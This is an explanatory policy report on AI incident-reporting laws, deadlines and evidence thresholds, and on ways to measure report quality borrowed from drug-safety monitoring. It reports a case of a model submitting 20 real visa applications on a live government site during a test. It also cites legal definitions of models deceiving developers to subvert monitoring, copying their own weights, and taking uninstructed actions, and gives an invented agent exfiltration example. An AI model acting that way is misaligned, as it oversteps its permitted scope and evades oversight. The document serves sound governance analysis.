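# How reporting deadlines and evidence thresholds shape the quality of AI incident reports

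## What AI incident rules require and when

An AI incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system, which the developer sends to a public authority or to a body shared by several developers. Airlines, drug makers and companies that lose personal data have long had to file similar reports. AI incident reporting began with public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require some AI companies to report certain events within a fixed time, and three US federal agencies have published voluntary practices for incident reporting.

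Most of these rules concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Drafters must decide which events count, how sure the developer must be of the facts, and how soon the report is due. A developer with one day to report will know little, but one allowed to wait for proof of cause may report after the harm has spread, or never.

### What a report is for

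In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a model had accessed a government website during a test. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. Anthropic itself told the government what had happened (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

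Officials can use such a report to respond to the event. The State Department would want to find the 20 applications, void them, and make sure no more were coming. For that it needs dates, the name of the form and a way to recognise the entries, and it needs them quickly. It can act without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

A regulator or court that wants to hold the developer to account needs to know what the company knew, when it knew it, and which safeguards it had in place. It can wait longer for this information, but the facts must be reliable and the evidence must survive until someone examines it. Preserving evidence can conflict with a fast response, because the obvious first step is to change the model so that the incident stops, and that change may destroy the traces of what went wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, a company investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities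 before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Learning how to prevent future incidents requires another kind of report. An engineer at a rival company would learn much less from the number of visa applications than from knowing why the model went to the open web when a page failed to load, which control should have stopped it, and whether other models do the same. Finding this out takes log analysis and perhaps weeks of work. The findings are more useful alongside many similar reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that caused no reportable harm but easily could have. Learning also depends on candour, but Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed and what engineers knew helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

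Existing forms differ in which of these uses they support. California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. That is enough for an official to open a file and call the company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists nine items, including the chain of events, the harm and its victims, a root cause analysis covering the inputs and any safeguards that failed, and patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. An engineer could learn from such a report, but nobody could complete it in two days.

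### Severity, evidence and time

Laws on incident reporting often run together three things that a drafter can set separately.

The *severity threshold* is how bad an event must be, or could have been, before it is reportable. The *evidence threshold* is how certain the developer must be that the event happened, or that the AI caused it, before a report is due. The two can be set independently. A legislature could require reports of trivial events but only once the developer has proved the cause, or reports of deaths alone but on mere suspicion. The *deadline* is the time allowed for reporting, counted from a moment called the *clock start*. Two rules with the same 15-day deadline can produce reports months apart if their evidence thresholds or clock starts differ.

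In a single sentence, Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI systems in sensitive uses, sets an evidence threshold for immediate reporting and an outer time limit that runs from a different moment. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, to report immediately after it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". In any event, the provider must report within 15 days after it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

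The Act leaves some doubt about whether the outer limit applies while the cause is still unknown. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms, so causation is part of the definition. A provider that knows a person was badly injured, but not whether its system played a part, could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident and that the 15 days have not begun. The words "in any event" suggest that the limit applies anyway, since it would add almost nothing if it depended on the same finding as the immediate duty. This second reading seems better, but drafters of new rules would do well to word them so that the first is not possible.

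The same article lowers the evidence threshold as the harm gets worse. When someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days of awareness at the latest. When the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states), the text contains no separate test of cause, and the limit is two days. This pattern makes sense because in more serious incidents, more people may be hurt while the provider waits for certainty.

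### The rules side by side

The main rules at the end of 2026 compare as follows. The California and New York entries are based on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Which events | Evidence threshold | Clock start | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate test of cause | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | Immediately, at most 2 days | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start later |
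| EU AI Act, Article 73 | As above | As above | Death of a person | Suspected causal relationship | As above | At most 10 days | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | As above | As above | Other serious incidents | Causal link or its reasonable likelihood | As above | At most 15 days | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | None stated | None stated | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
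| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | (a) Infrastructure disruption; (b) serious cybersecurity breach; (c) death; (d) other serious harm | Causal link established, or suspected with reasonable likelihood | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | (a) 2 days; (b) 5 days; (c) 10 days; (d) 15 days | Voluntary, published 2025 |
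| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | None beyond discovery | Discovery | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Determination, or learning those facts | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, urgent cases | Frontier developer | An appropriate authority | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | None beyond discovery | Discovery | 24 hours | As for each law |
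| US federal key practices | Organisations training or evaluating highly capable AI agents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents and near misses | No binding test | No binding start | No binding deadline | Voluntary, published October 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, with a 72-hour deadline that applies from the start of 2027.

### The European rules after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act sets separate reporting duties for two kinds of product. Article 73 covers high-risk AI *systems*, which are finished products for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose *models* with systemic risk, which are the most capable of the models that other companies build on. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computational operations.

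In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the main obligations for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems in the listed sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, and AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not affect it, and it has applied since 2 August 2026.

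In practice the postponement still affects Article 73, because the article applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are delayed. The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start. The Act will apply to their operators only if the design changes significantly after that date, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for use by public authorities. These provisions seem to leave Article 73 with few incidents to cover before December 2027, so the fact that it has been in force since August 2026 does not mean that reports are already coming in. Some older systems may never fall under it.

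The amendments also changed who receives the reports. Under the original rule, a provider reported to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. A new paragraph in the European Commission's *Article 75* page redirects some of these reports to the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor for AI. It applies where the same company or corporate group developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on, and where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Providers still report nationally for some systems, including AI in regulated products and systems for running critical infrastructure. The deadlines stay the same. If a frontier developer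 sells its own high-risk applications, the AI Office may receive its reports under both Article 73 and Article 55, whose deadlines are counted from different moments.

Companies also seem to lack final official guidance on interpreting Article 73. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

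Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. It has applied since 2 August 2025. The specific deadlines come from a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Developers can choose to sign the code as a way of showing compliance, though the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets four deadlines. Three match those of Article 73: two days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The fourth gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether an outsider copies them or the model copies itself.

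The code's reporting period also starts later than the one in Article 73. It starts when the developer becomes aware of *its model's involvement* in the incident. If a regional power failure makes the news on a Monday and the developer finds out three weeks later that its model was involved, the two days start from that finding. This is probably the only workable rule for a company that sells a model to thousands of others, since it cannot investigate every accident in the news. But the rule also gives more time to a developer that makes less effort to find out whether its model was involved.

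The first report under the code can leave out the root cause analysis and the patterns, but signatories must note what they do not yet know. They must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They may cover several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Article 73 also allows an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, but sets no deadline for the complete report. According to the code's recitals, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

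It remains unclear whether a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident under the Act. The Act defines serious incidents by a list of harms: death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include cybersecurity breaches, although the code sets a deadline for reporting them. Commentators differ on how much the Act requires companies to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face reportable but doubts that future incidents will be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report OpenAI filed.

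### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

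The two states use the same severity threshold, the "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four branches:

- unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury
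- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures 50 or more people, or causes $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, serious autonomous misconduct or escape from control.

The deception branch is the only one that makes an event reportable when it causes no harm. It excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Otherwise, developers that test for deception would have to file more reports than those that don't. But the exclusion also means that authorities may not learn of the warning signs these tests are built to find.

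California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but does not specify how certain they must be for an incident to count as discovered. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or from when they learn facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition will usually be met first. Because it depends on what the developer knew, a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing its formal determination. Much of the practical difference between the two laws may come from this wording rather than from the number of days allowed.

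Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident is found to pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to an authority able to act on it. This duty serves only the first of the aims above, a fast response.

California also encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold, without requiring it. New York has no such clause.

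### The federal definitions

No federal statute sets a comparable deadline for frontier developers. But in October 2026, according to Hoefer, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. The agencies were CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) and the NSA (the National Security Agency).

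*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) mainly contributes two definitions. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. An *SI control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The definition covers incidents in development, testing or use, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples go well beyond hacking and include agents making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission or moving physical machinery.

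"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If someone hides a malicious command in a web page and the agent obeys it, a trick called prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. The agencies use this criterion to separate control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without direction from anyone.

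An *SI control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The European code has a similar term for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the code, reports include near misses only as supporting data about an incident that did happen, whereas the federal practices treat them as worth sharing in their own right.

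The visa applications fit the federal definition well. They caused no death or injury, so in California they would be reportable only under the deception branch, and the known facts do not suggest that it applies. Of these rules, the federal text covers harmless boundary-crossing most clearly, but it is voluntary. It also lacks a common severity scale, which the agencies list as future work. For now they tell developers to set their own criteria and scores, so two companies could both follow the practices and still set different thresholds for "significant".

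### How little the rules agree

The EU, California and New York use six different reporting deadlines, from 24 hours to 15 days, in addition to the EU's "without undue delay". They disagree more about which events count. Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the European code has five days to report the theft. In California and New York, the theft is not a critical safety incident unless death or bodily injury follows. Under the federal practices, it is a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident because the attacker was human. If the model had copied its own weights without instruction, the federal classification would change but the code's would not.

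How to count incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Anthropic's 20 applications over two separate months could be counted either way, and a regulator comparing developers by number of reports would get very different totals depending on the method.

Rules are even sparser outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI, as of July 2026, in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They coded each provision separately and recorded confirmed gaps. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define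 general-purpose AI. Reporting duties mostly use channels built for other purposes, so they fall on whoever the older rules already covered. This is typically a company that uses or sells an application, and seldom the company that trained the model and holds the logs.

The survey also found gaps that Gomez and colleagues had earlier identified in both SB 53 and the EU Act. The rules have no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible.

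## How to measure the quality of incident reports

The number of reports received is a poor measure of whether a reporting rule works. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that this number depends on how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. If the number doubles, a regulator can't tell from it alone which of the three has changed. Regulators need several measures to judge a rule because it can fail in several ways.

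### Five measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Reportable events that someone reported ÷ all reportable events |
| Timeliness | Reports received within a fixed number of days of discovery ÷ all reports received |
| Completeness | Needed fields filled with usable information ÷ all needed fields, averaged over the reports |
| Informative share | Reports that changed what the recipient believed or did about a risk ÷ all reports received |
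| Signal yield | Signals found ÷ hours spent reviewing reports |

Underreporting is one minus coverage. A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a hazard and justifies investigation.

These measures can conflict. Suppose six reportable events occur in a year, and developers must report within three days of discovery, on suspicion alone. The regulator's form has ten needed fields. Six reports arrive, but Report E concerns an event that was not reportable, and nobody reports one of the six reportable events.

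| Report | Reportable event? | Days after discovery | Fields filled (of 10) | Informative by itself? | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 3 | No | 2 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 4 | No | 3 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 3 | No | 2 |
| D | Yes | 3 | 2 | No | 2 |
| E | No | 1 | 4 | No | 3 |
| F | Yes | 20 | 9 | Yes | 8 |

An analyst can identify one hazard from report F alone. Reports A, B and C each describe an agent that left its test environment when a page failed to load. Each incident looks like a fluke on its own, but an analyst who reads all three reports finds evidence of a second hazard.

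If the law had required a report only after the developer had proved the cause, and developers had proved it only for F, the regulator would have received one report instead of six.

| Measure | Report on suspicion | Report on proof |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5/6 = 83% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Timeliness (three days) | 5/6 = 83% | 0/1 = 0% |
| Completeness | 25/60 = 42% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Informative share | 1/6 = 17% | 1/1 = 100% |
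| Signal yield | 2/20 = 0.10 per hour | 1/8 = 0.125 per hour |

The proof rule scores better on three of the five measures, but under it the regulator does not learn about five out of six events. Its signal yield is higher even though it produces half as many signals, so a regulator should publish the number of signals alongside the yield.

The choice of starting point can distort timeliness. If the legal deadline ran from proof of cause, F would count as on time and the proof rule would score 100 per cent. Comparisons between regimes therefore need a common starting point, even if their legal deadlines run from different events. Timeliness also leaves out reports that are never filed, so it is misleading without a measure of coverage.

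### Estimating the events that nobody reported

Coverage is the hardest of the five to compute, because its denominator includes events the regulator doesn't know about. Drug safety researchers have long dealt with this problem, mostly by listing every adverse reaction they find in hospital records or by following a group of patients closely, then checking how many reached the official reporting system. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, of which only 4 per cent had reached the national monitoring programme. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single centre, the figure was 71.6 per cent.

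When researchers can't match individual cases, they can compare rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of reactions people reported unprompted per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number per 10,000 doses used in a study that actively followed users. An AI version would need a measure of use, such as the number of agent runs, but Mengesha and colleagues note that such data are missing or private for most kinds of AI harm.

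A third method, capture-recapture, comes from ecologists who wanted to count animals they could not see. It needs two independent lists of the same kind of event over the same period. Suppose developers reported *a* = 40 events to a regulator, a public database recorded *b* = 30, and *m* = 12 appear on both. The regulator's list caught 12 of the database's 30 events, or 40 per cent. If the lists are independent, it should also have caught about 40 per cent of all events, so the total is

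N ≈ ab/m = (40 × 30)/12 = 100.

The two lists together hold 58 different events, which leaves about 42 that neither caught.

The estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent, and they may not be, because conspicuous events tend to reach both the regulator and the press, while quiet ones tend to reach neither. Suppose the same lists came from 30 conspicuous events and 150 quiet ones. Developers reported 20 of the conspicuous events and the database recorded 15, with 10 in common. The counts for the quiet events were also 20 and 15, but with only 2 in common. The totals are still 40, 30 and 12, so the formula still gives 100. The true number is 180, which means developers reported 22 per cent of events, not 40 per cent. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answer here, but only because the analyst knows which group each event belongs to.

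Positive dependence of this kind makes a regime look better than it is, while negative dependence makes it look worse. For example, if the database's editors skip events that the regulator has already published, fewer events appear on both lists and the estimated total rises. The estimate also rises if researchers fail to recognise the same event on both lists.

### What drug reporting shows about coverage

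The best-known estimate of underreporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those in a spontaneous reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent.

Under-reporting was high even for serious adverse drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95 per cent. In nineteen studies of particular drugs paired with particular serious reactions, it was 85 per cent.

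The 94 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for companies with a legal duty to report. Spontaneous systems depend heavily on doctors, other health workers and patients, who must notice a symptom, suspect a drug and find time to write a report, often without being required to. Frontier developers have logs and lawyers and face penalties for not reporting, and their reporting laws cover only a few kinds of serious event. These differences should all raise the share of events that get reported. But developers also have a stronger reason not to report, because a report concerns their own product and could expose them to a lawsuit. A doctor who reports a rash rarely exposes their employer to one. We cannot tell from the review which effect is larger, but it does show that a database can hold many reports and still miss most of the events it was set up to record.

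### Scoring completeness with vigiGrade

Completeness is much easier to measure because it doesn't depend on an unknown total. The simplest method is to count the fields that were filled in, but some fields matter more than others. In a report of a suspected drug side effect, for example, an investigator can conclude almost nothing without knowing whether the patient fell ill before or after taking the drug, even if the rest of the form is complete.

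Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, built a score around this point for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions. The score starts at 1 for each pair of a drug and a suspected reaction. Each missing item then multiplies it by a factor:

- 0.5 for the time between the start of treatment and the reaction
- 0.7 each for the reason for treatment, the outcome, the patient's sex and the patient's age
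- 0.9 each for the dose, the country, the reporter's occupation, the type of report and free-text comments

The score is C = (1 − P<sub>1</sub>)(1 − P<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − P<sub>10</sub>), where P<sub>i</sub> is the penalty for item *i*, or zero if the item is present. A vague answer carries a smaller penalty than a blank. For example, giving an age group instead of an age multiplies the score by 0.9. If a report names several suspected drugs or reactions, its score is the average over all drug-reaction pairs. The lowest possible score is 0.07.

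Bergvall and colleagues multiplied the penalties so that a single serious gap could pull the whole score down. For example, a report that lacks only age and dose scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, though eight of its ten items are present. They called a report well documented if it scored above 0.8, which allows at most two items to be missing, each with a multiplier of 0.9.

Three medically trained experts set the weights by consensus, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. The score also ignores facts that appear only in the free-text narrative, and it doesn't check whether an answer is true. A report earns full marks for timing even when the timing makes it unlikely that the drug was the cause.

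Of the 3.3 million reports that entered VigiBase between January 2007 and January 2012, 13 per cent were well documented, and the median score was 0.41. Among reports from Italy, 65 per cent were well documented. Twenty-four per cent of physicians' reports were well documented, compared with 4 per cent of consumers' reports. But in Denmark, where an online tool asked patients for a few key facts, more than three in five consumer reports were well documented.

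A longer form did not produce fuller reports. Only 11 per cent of reports in a newer, more extensive electronic format were well documented, compared with 22 per cent in the older one. The share was 29 per cent for reports in the new format that came through the WHO programme's own entry tool. The countries with the best rates also asked doctors or patients for more information when a first report lacked detail.

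Scoring every report also exposed some clerical errors. The average completeness score for US reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30 in 2011 because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had begun sending the unit for patients' ages in the wrong code. The reports still included the ages, but VigiBase could not read them. A regulator that sees a sudden drop in completeness should check its own software before assuming that reporters are leaving out information.

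Bergvall and colleagues also asked whether 15-day reporting deadlines had contributed to a fall in the share of well-documented reports, from around 25 per cent before 1980 to 13 per cent. They did not test the idea, and noted that the decline also seemed to coincide with mandatory reporting by industry and the new format. A later analysis, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, describes the score as fairly stable over the life of the database, with the mean rising from 0.35 before 2015 to 0.38 afterwards. Neither set of figures is good evidence about deadlines, and the two are hard to compare because the later paper's average for the years before 2015 is well below the 0.45 that Bergvall and colleagues found up to 2012.

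### Companies' reports and direct reports

AI laws place the duty to report on companies, so the quality of drug companies' reports is more relevant here than the global average. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious reactions, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Drug Topics' *Incomplete AERs compromise drug safety monitoring* (2015) describes a study of more than 847,000 reports that the FDA received in the year to March 2014, by Thomas Moore and colleagues at the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation. They counted a report as reasonably complete if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. Pharmafile's *Pharma adverse event FDA reports are inadequate* (2015) records that 85 per cent of serious reports sent directly to the FDA met this low bar, compared with 49.4 per cent of those from manufacturers.

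The gap also appears outside the United States. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on three classes of diabetes drug. In Canada, direct reports had 82 per cent of the available fields filled, and company reports had 57 per cent. In the UK, direct reports had 80 per cent or more filled, and company reports had 69 per cent. The study suggests that companies may not collect information on a standard form, and that the law requires them to pass on whatever they hear, even if it is incomplete. A doctor with incomplete information can decide not to report, and a report that is never filed doesn't lower the average completeness of direct reports.

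The legal duty to report therefore probably lowers average completeness while adding useful reports. Prescrire's *Pharmacovigilance* (2015) gives Moore's figures for all reports, serious or not. Of about 29,000 direct reports, 81 per cent were reasonably complete. Companies submitted 96.5 per cent of all reports, and 46 per cent of theirs were reasonably complete, so they supplied about 376,000 reasonably complete reports and everyone else about 23,000.

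But the rate of reasonably complete reports varies widely between companies, from 77.7 per cent at Ariad to 0.9 per cent at Par, according to Drug Topics. These firms worked under the same federal rules, so neither the deadline nor the reporting duty can explain the difference by itself. Their products and contact with patients differ, and some firms may have asked fewer questions.

Measured quality also depends on the formula used. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) found average completeness of 73 to 85 per cent in four national databases, but only 30 to 51 per cent of reports had every available field filled. The researchers could not use vigiGrade because the public versions of the databases leave out the time to onset. Outsiders will be able to check the quality of AI incident reports only if the public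 versions include the most important fields.

### One incident or many

Coverage and informative share both depend on what counts as one incident. If Anthropic describes its 20 visa applications in a single report, coverage is 100 per cent when the regulator counts each failure, but 5 per cent when it counts each report as one event. Sidhu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one model harms many people through many separate deployments.

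Bundling can also improve a score without adding any facts. In the invented example, if the developer had put A, B and C into one report, the pattern would have been obvious. The regulator would have received four reports, two of them informative, and the informative share would have risen from 17 to 50 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of database entries can differ greatly from the number of harms. They looked for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Some entries described one person, three reported safety tests, and three were composites, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

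Their remedy is to define the unit before counting, by asking a question such as "among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these events per year?" A reporting form can similarly have separate fields for the underlying failure, the number of times it occurred and the number of people harmed. A shared identifier for each failure would link later reports about it and help when two firms report the same event. Coverage could then be based on failures when the aim is prevention, and on occurrences when the aim is to hold a developer to account.

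### What regulators can compute for AI today

An authority that receives AI incident reports can already measure how many arrive on time if it knows when the developer discovered each event. California's form records the date of the incident, but the 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so the form should also record the discovery date. Researchers have made the same calculation for drugs and found that companies sent about 10 per cent of reports on serious or unexpected adverse events late, according to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015).

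Completeness can also be measured, but only against an agreed list of fields. The same report could score 100 per cent on California's four items and badly on the European code's nine. An AI version of vigiGrade would need to weight the fields, presumably with the heaviest penalties for omitting the model's version, the permissions it had or the sequence of its actions. *Vigi4Eudra-score* adapts vigiGrade to the European Union's drug-reaction database, which is a precedent for applying the method to new data. For now, outsiders can't score the reports because, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, neither the EU nor the state laws require authorities to publish them.

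To measure the informative share, officials need only note whether each report changed anything. Because this is a judgement, two officials should rate a sample independently to see how often they agree. The effort is worthwhile because most reports can turn out to be uninformative, as FDA officials found with expedited safety reports from drug trials (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). To measure signal yield, officials need a log of reviewing hours and an agreed definition of a signal. This measure will mean little while severity thresholds are so high that an authority may see only a handful of reports a year.

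There is no reliable count of all AI incidents against which to measure coverage, the share that gets reported. Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two independent lists, but it is a poor fit at present, partly because the public often learns of an incident from the developer, so public and developer lists are not independent. The estimate is also unstable when the lists are short. With lists of ten and six events, an overlap of two gives a total of 30 and an overlap of three gives 20, so one doubtful match changes the estimate by a third.

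An outside auditor could produce a better denominator by reading a random sample of a developer's logs and counting the reportable events in it, much as researchers search hospital records. The sample should include activity that the developer's monitors did not flag. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Even then, the auditor would miss harm that leaves no trace in the logs, such as an injury to someone who acted on a model's advice.

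## Choosing what starts the clock

A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days is incomplete until the drafter specifies when counting begins. An incident can unfold over weeks, and a rule can start the clock at almost any point in that time. If the clock starts later, the developer knows more when it reports but also has more influence over the start date.

### Six starting points on one timeline

In an invented incident from March 2027, a developer's AI agent copies a file of customer records to an outside server during a test. An automated monitor flags the transfer two days later, but nobody reads the alert until the following Monday. The table shows when a report would be due under a 72-hour rule and a 15-day rule, depending on when the clock starts.

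| Starting point | What happens | Date | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent copies the file | 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| First alert | The monitor flags the transfer | 3 March | 6 March | 18 March |
| Human awareness | An engineer reads the alert | 8 March | 11 March | 23 March |
| Reasonable belief | Logs make the team fairly sure that the agent sent the records out | 10 March | 13 March | 25 March |
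| Finding of cause | Engineers establish why the agent did it | 31 March | 3 April | 15 April |
| Finding of materiality | Executives decide that the incident matters to investors | 7 April | 10 April | 22 April |

A shorter reporting limit can produce a later report if its clock starts later. Suppose one law allows 15 days from when a person becomes aware of an incident, and another allows 72 hours from a finding of cause. If someone becomes aware on 8 March and investigators find the cause on 31 March, the first report is due on 23 March and the second on 3 April, 11 days later. The 72-hour deadline falls later whenever its clock starts more than 12 days after the 15-day clock, because the limits differ by 12 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same point when it proposed a reporting rule in 2024, explaining that a deadline of 24 hours from confirmation can fall later than one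 of 72 hours from reasonable belief, because confirmation may take days or weeks longer.

The real AI laws differ less than this. If "discovery" in California's law means human awareness, and the event were serious enough to qualify, California's report would be due on 23 March and New York's on 13 March. New York's report would be due later than California's only if the developer took more than 12 days after discovery to form a reasonable belief.

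The six moments can also happen at the same time or in a different order. When a company receives a ransom demand just as it discovers it is locked out of its computers, the alert, awareness and reasonable belief come at once. Executives may decide that an incident is material long before engineers can explain it.

### What "aware" means under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts its clock when an organisation becomes "aware" of a personal data breach. The organisation must then notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If it takes longer than 72 hours, it must give reasons.

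The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interprets "aware" in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. In the invented case, the organisation would reach that point on 10 March.

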